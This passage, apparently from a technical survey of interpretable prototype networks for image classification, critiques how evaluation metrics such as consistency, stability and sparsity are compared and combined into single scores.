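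*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* implements 22 metrics, 13 of them new, and applies them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The three networks include class-specific and shared prototypes, and designs with and without explicit prototype vectors. But three networks form only three pairs, so if there were no ties, tau between any two metrics could take only four values. A study of how well the metrics agree would need many more networks, preferably trained on the same backbone and scored on the same photographs.

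Some papers instead combine several metrics into one number. *This Looks Better than That* (2024), which introduces the ProtoPNeXt framework, averages consistency, stability and a new sparsity score that rewards a model for using fewer prototypes and fewer images to illustrate them. *Tell me why* does the same with its FunnyBirds results. A single number is convenient for tuning a network, but the ranking then depends on the weight given to each metric. With VGG-19, TesNet leads ProtoPool by 10.6 points in consistency and trails it by 4.5 in stability. An equal average of the two scores puts TesNet ahead by about three points, but ProtoPool would lead if stability counted for more than 70% of the total.

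Including sparsity in a score can favor a less coherent network. Nauta and Seifert argue that evaluators should not judge explanations by size alone, using a clip-art example in which one prototype for both suns and dogs is more compact than two separate ones. Averaging sparsity with consistency makes this trade-off harder to notice, because fewer prototypes can offset a loss of consistency.
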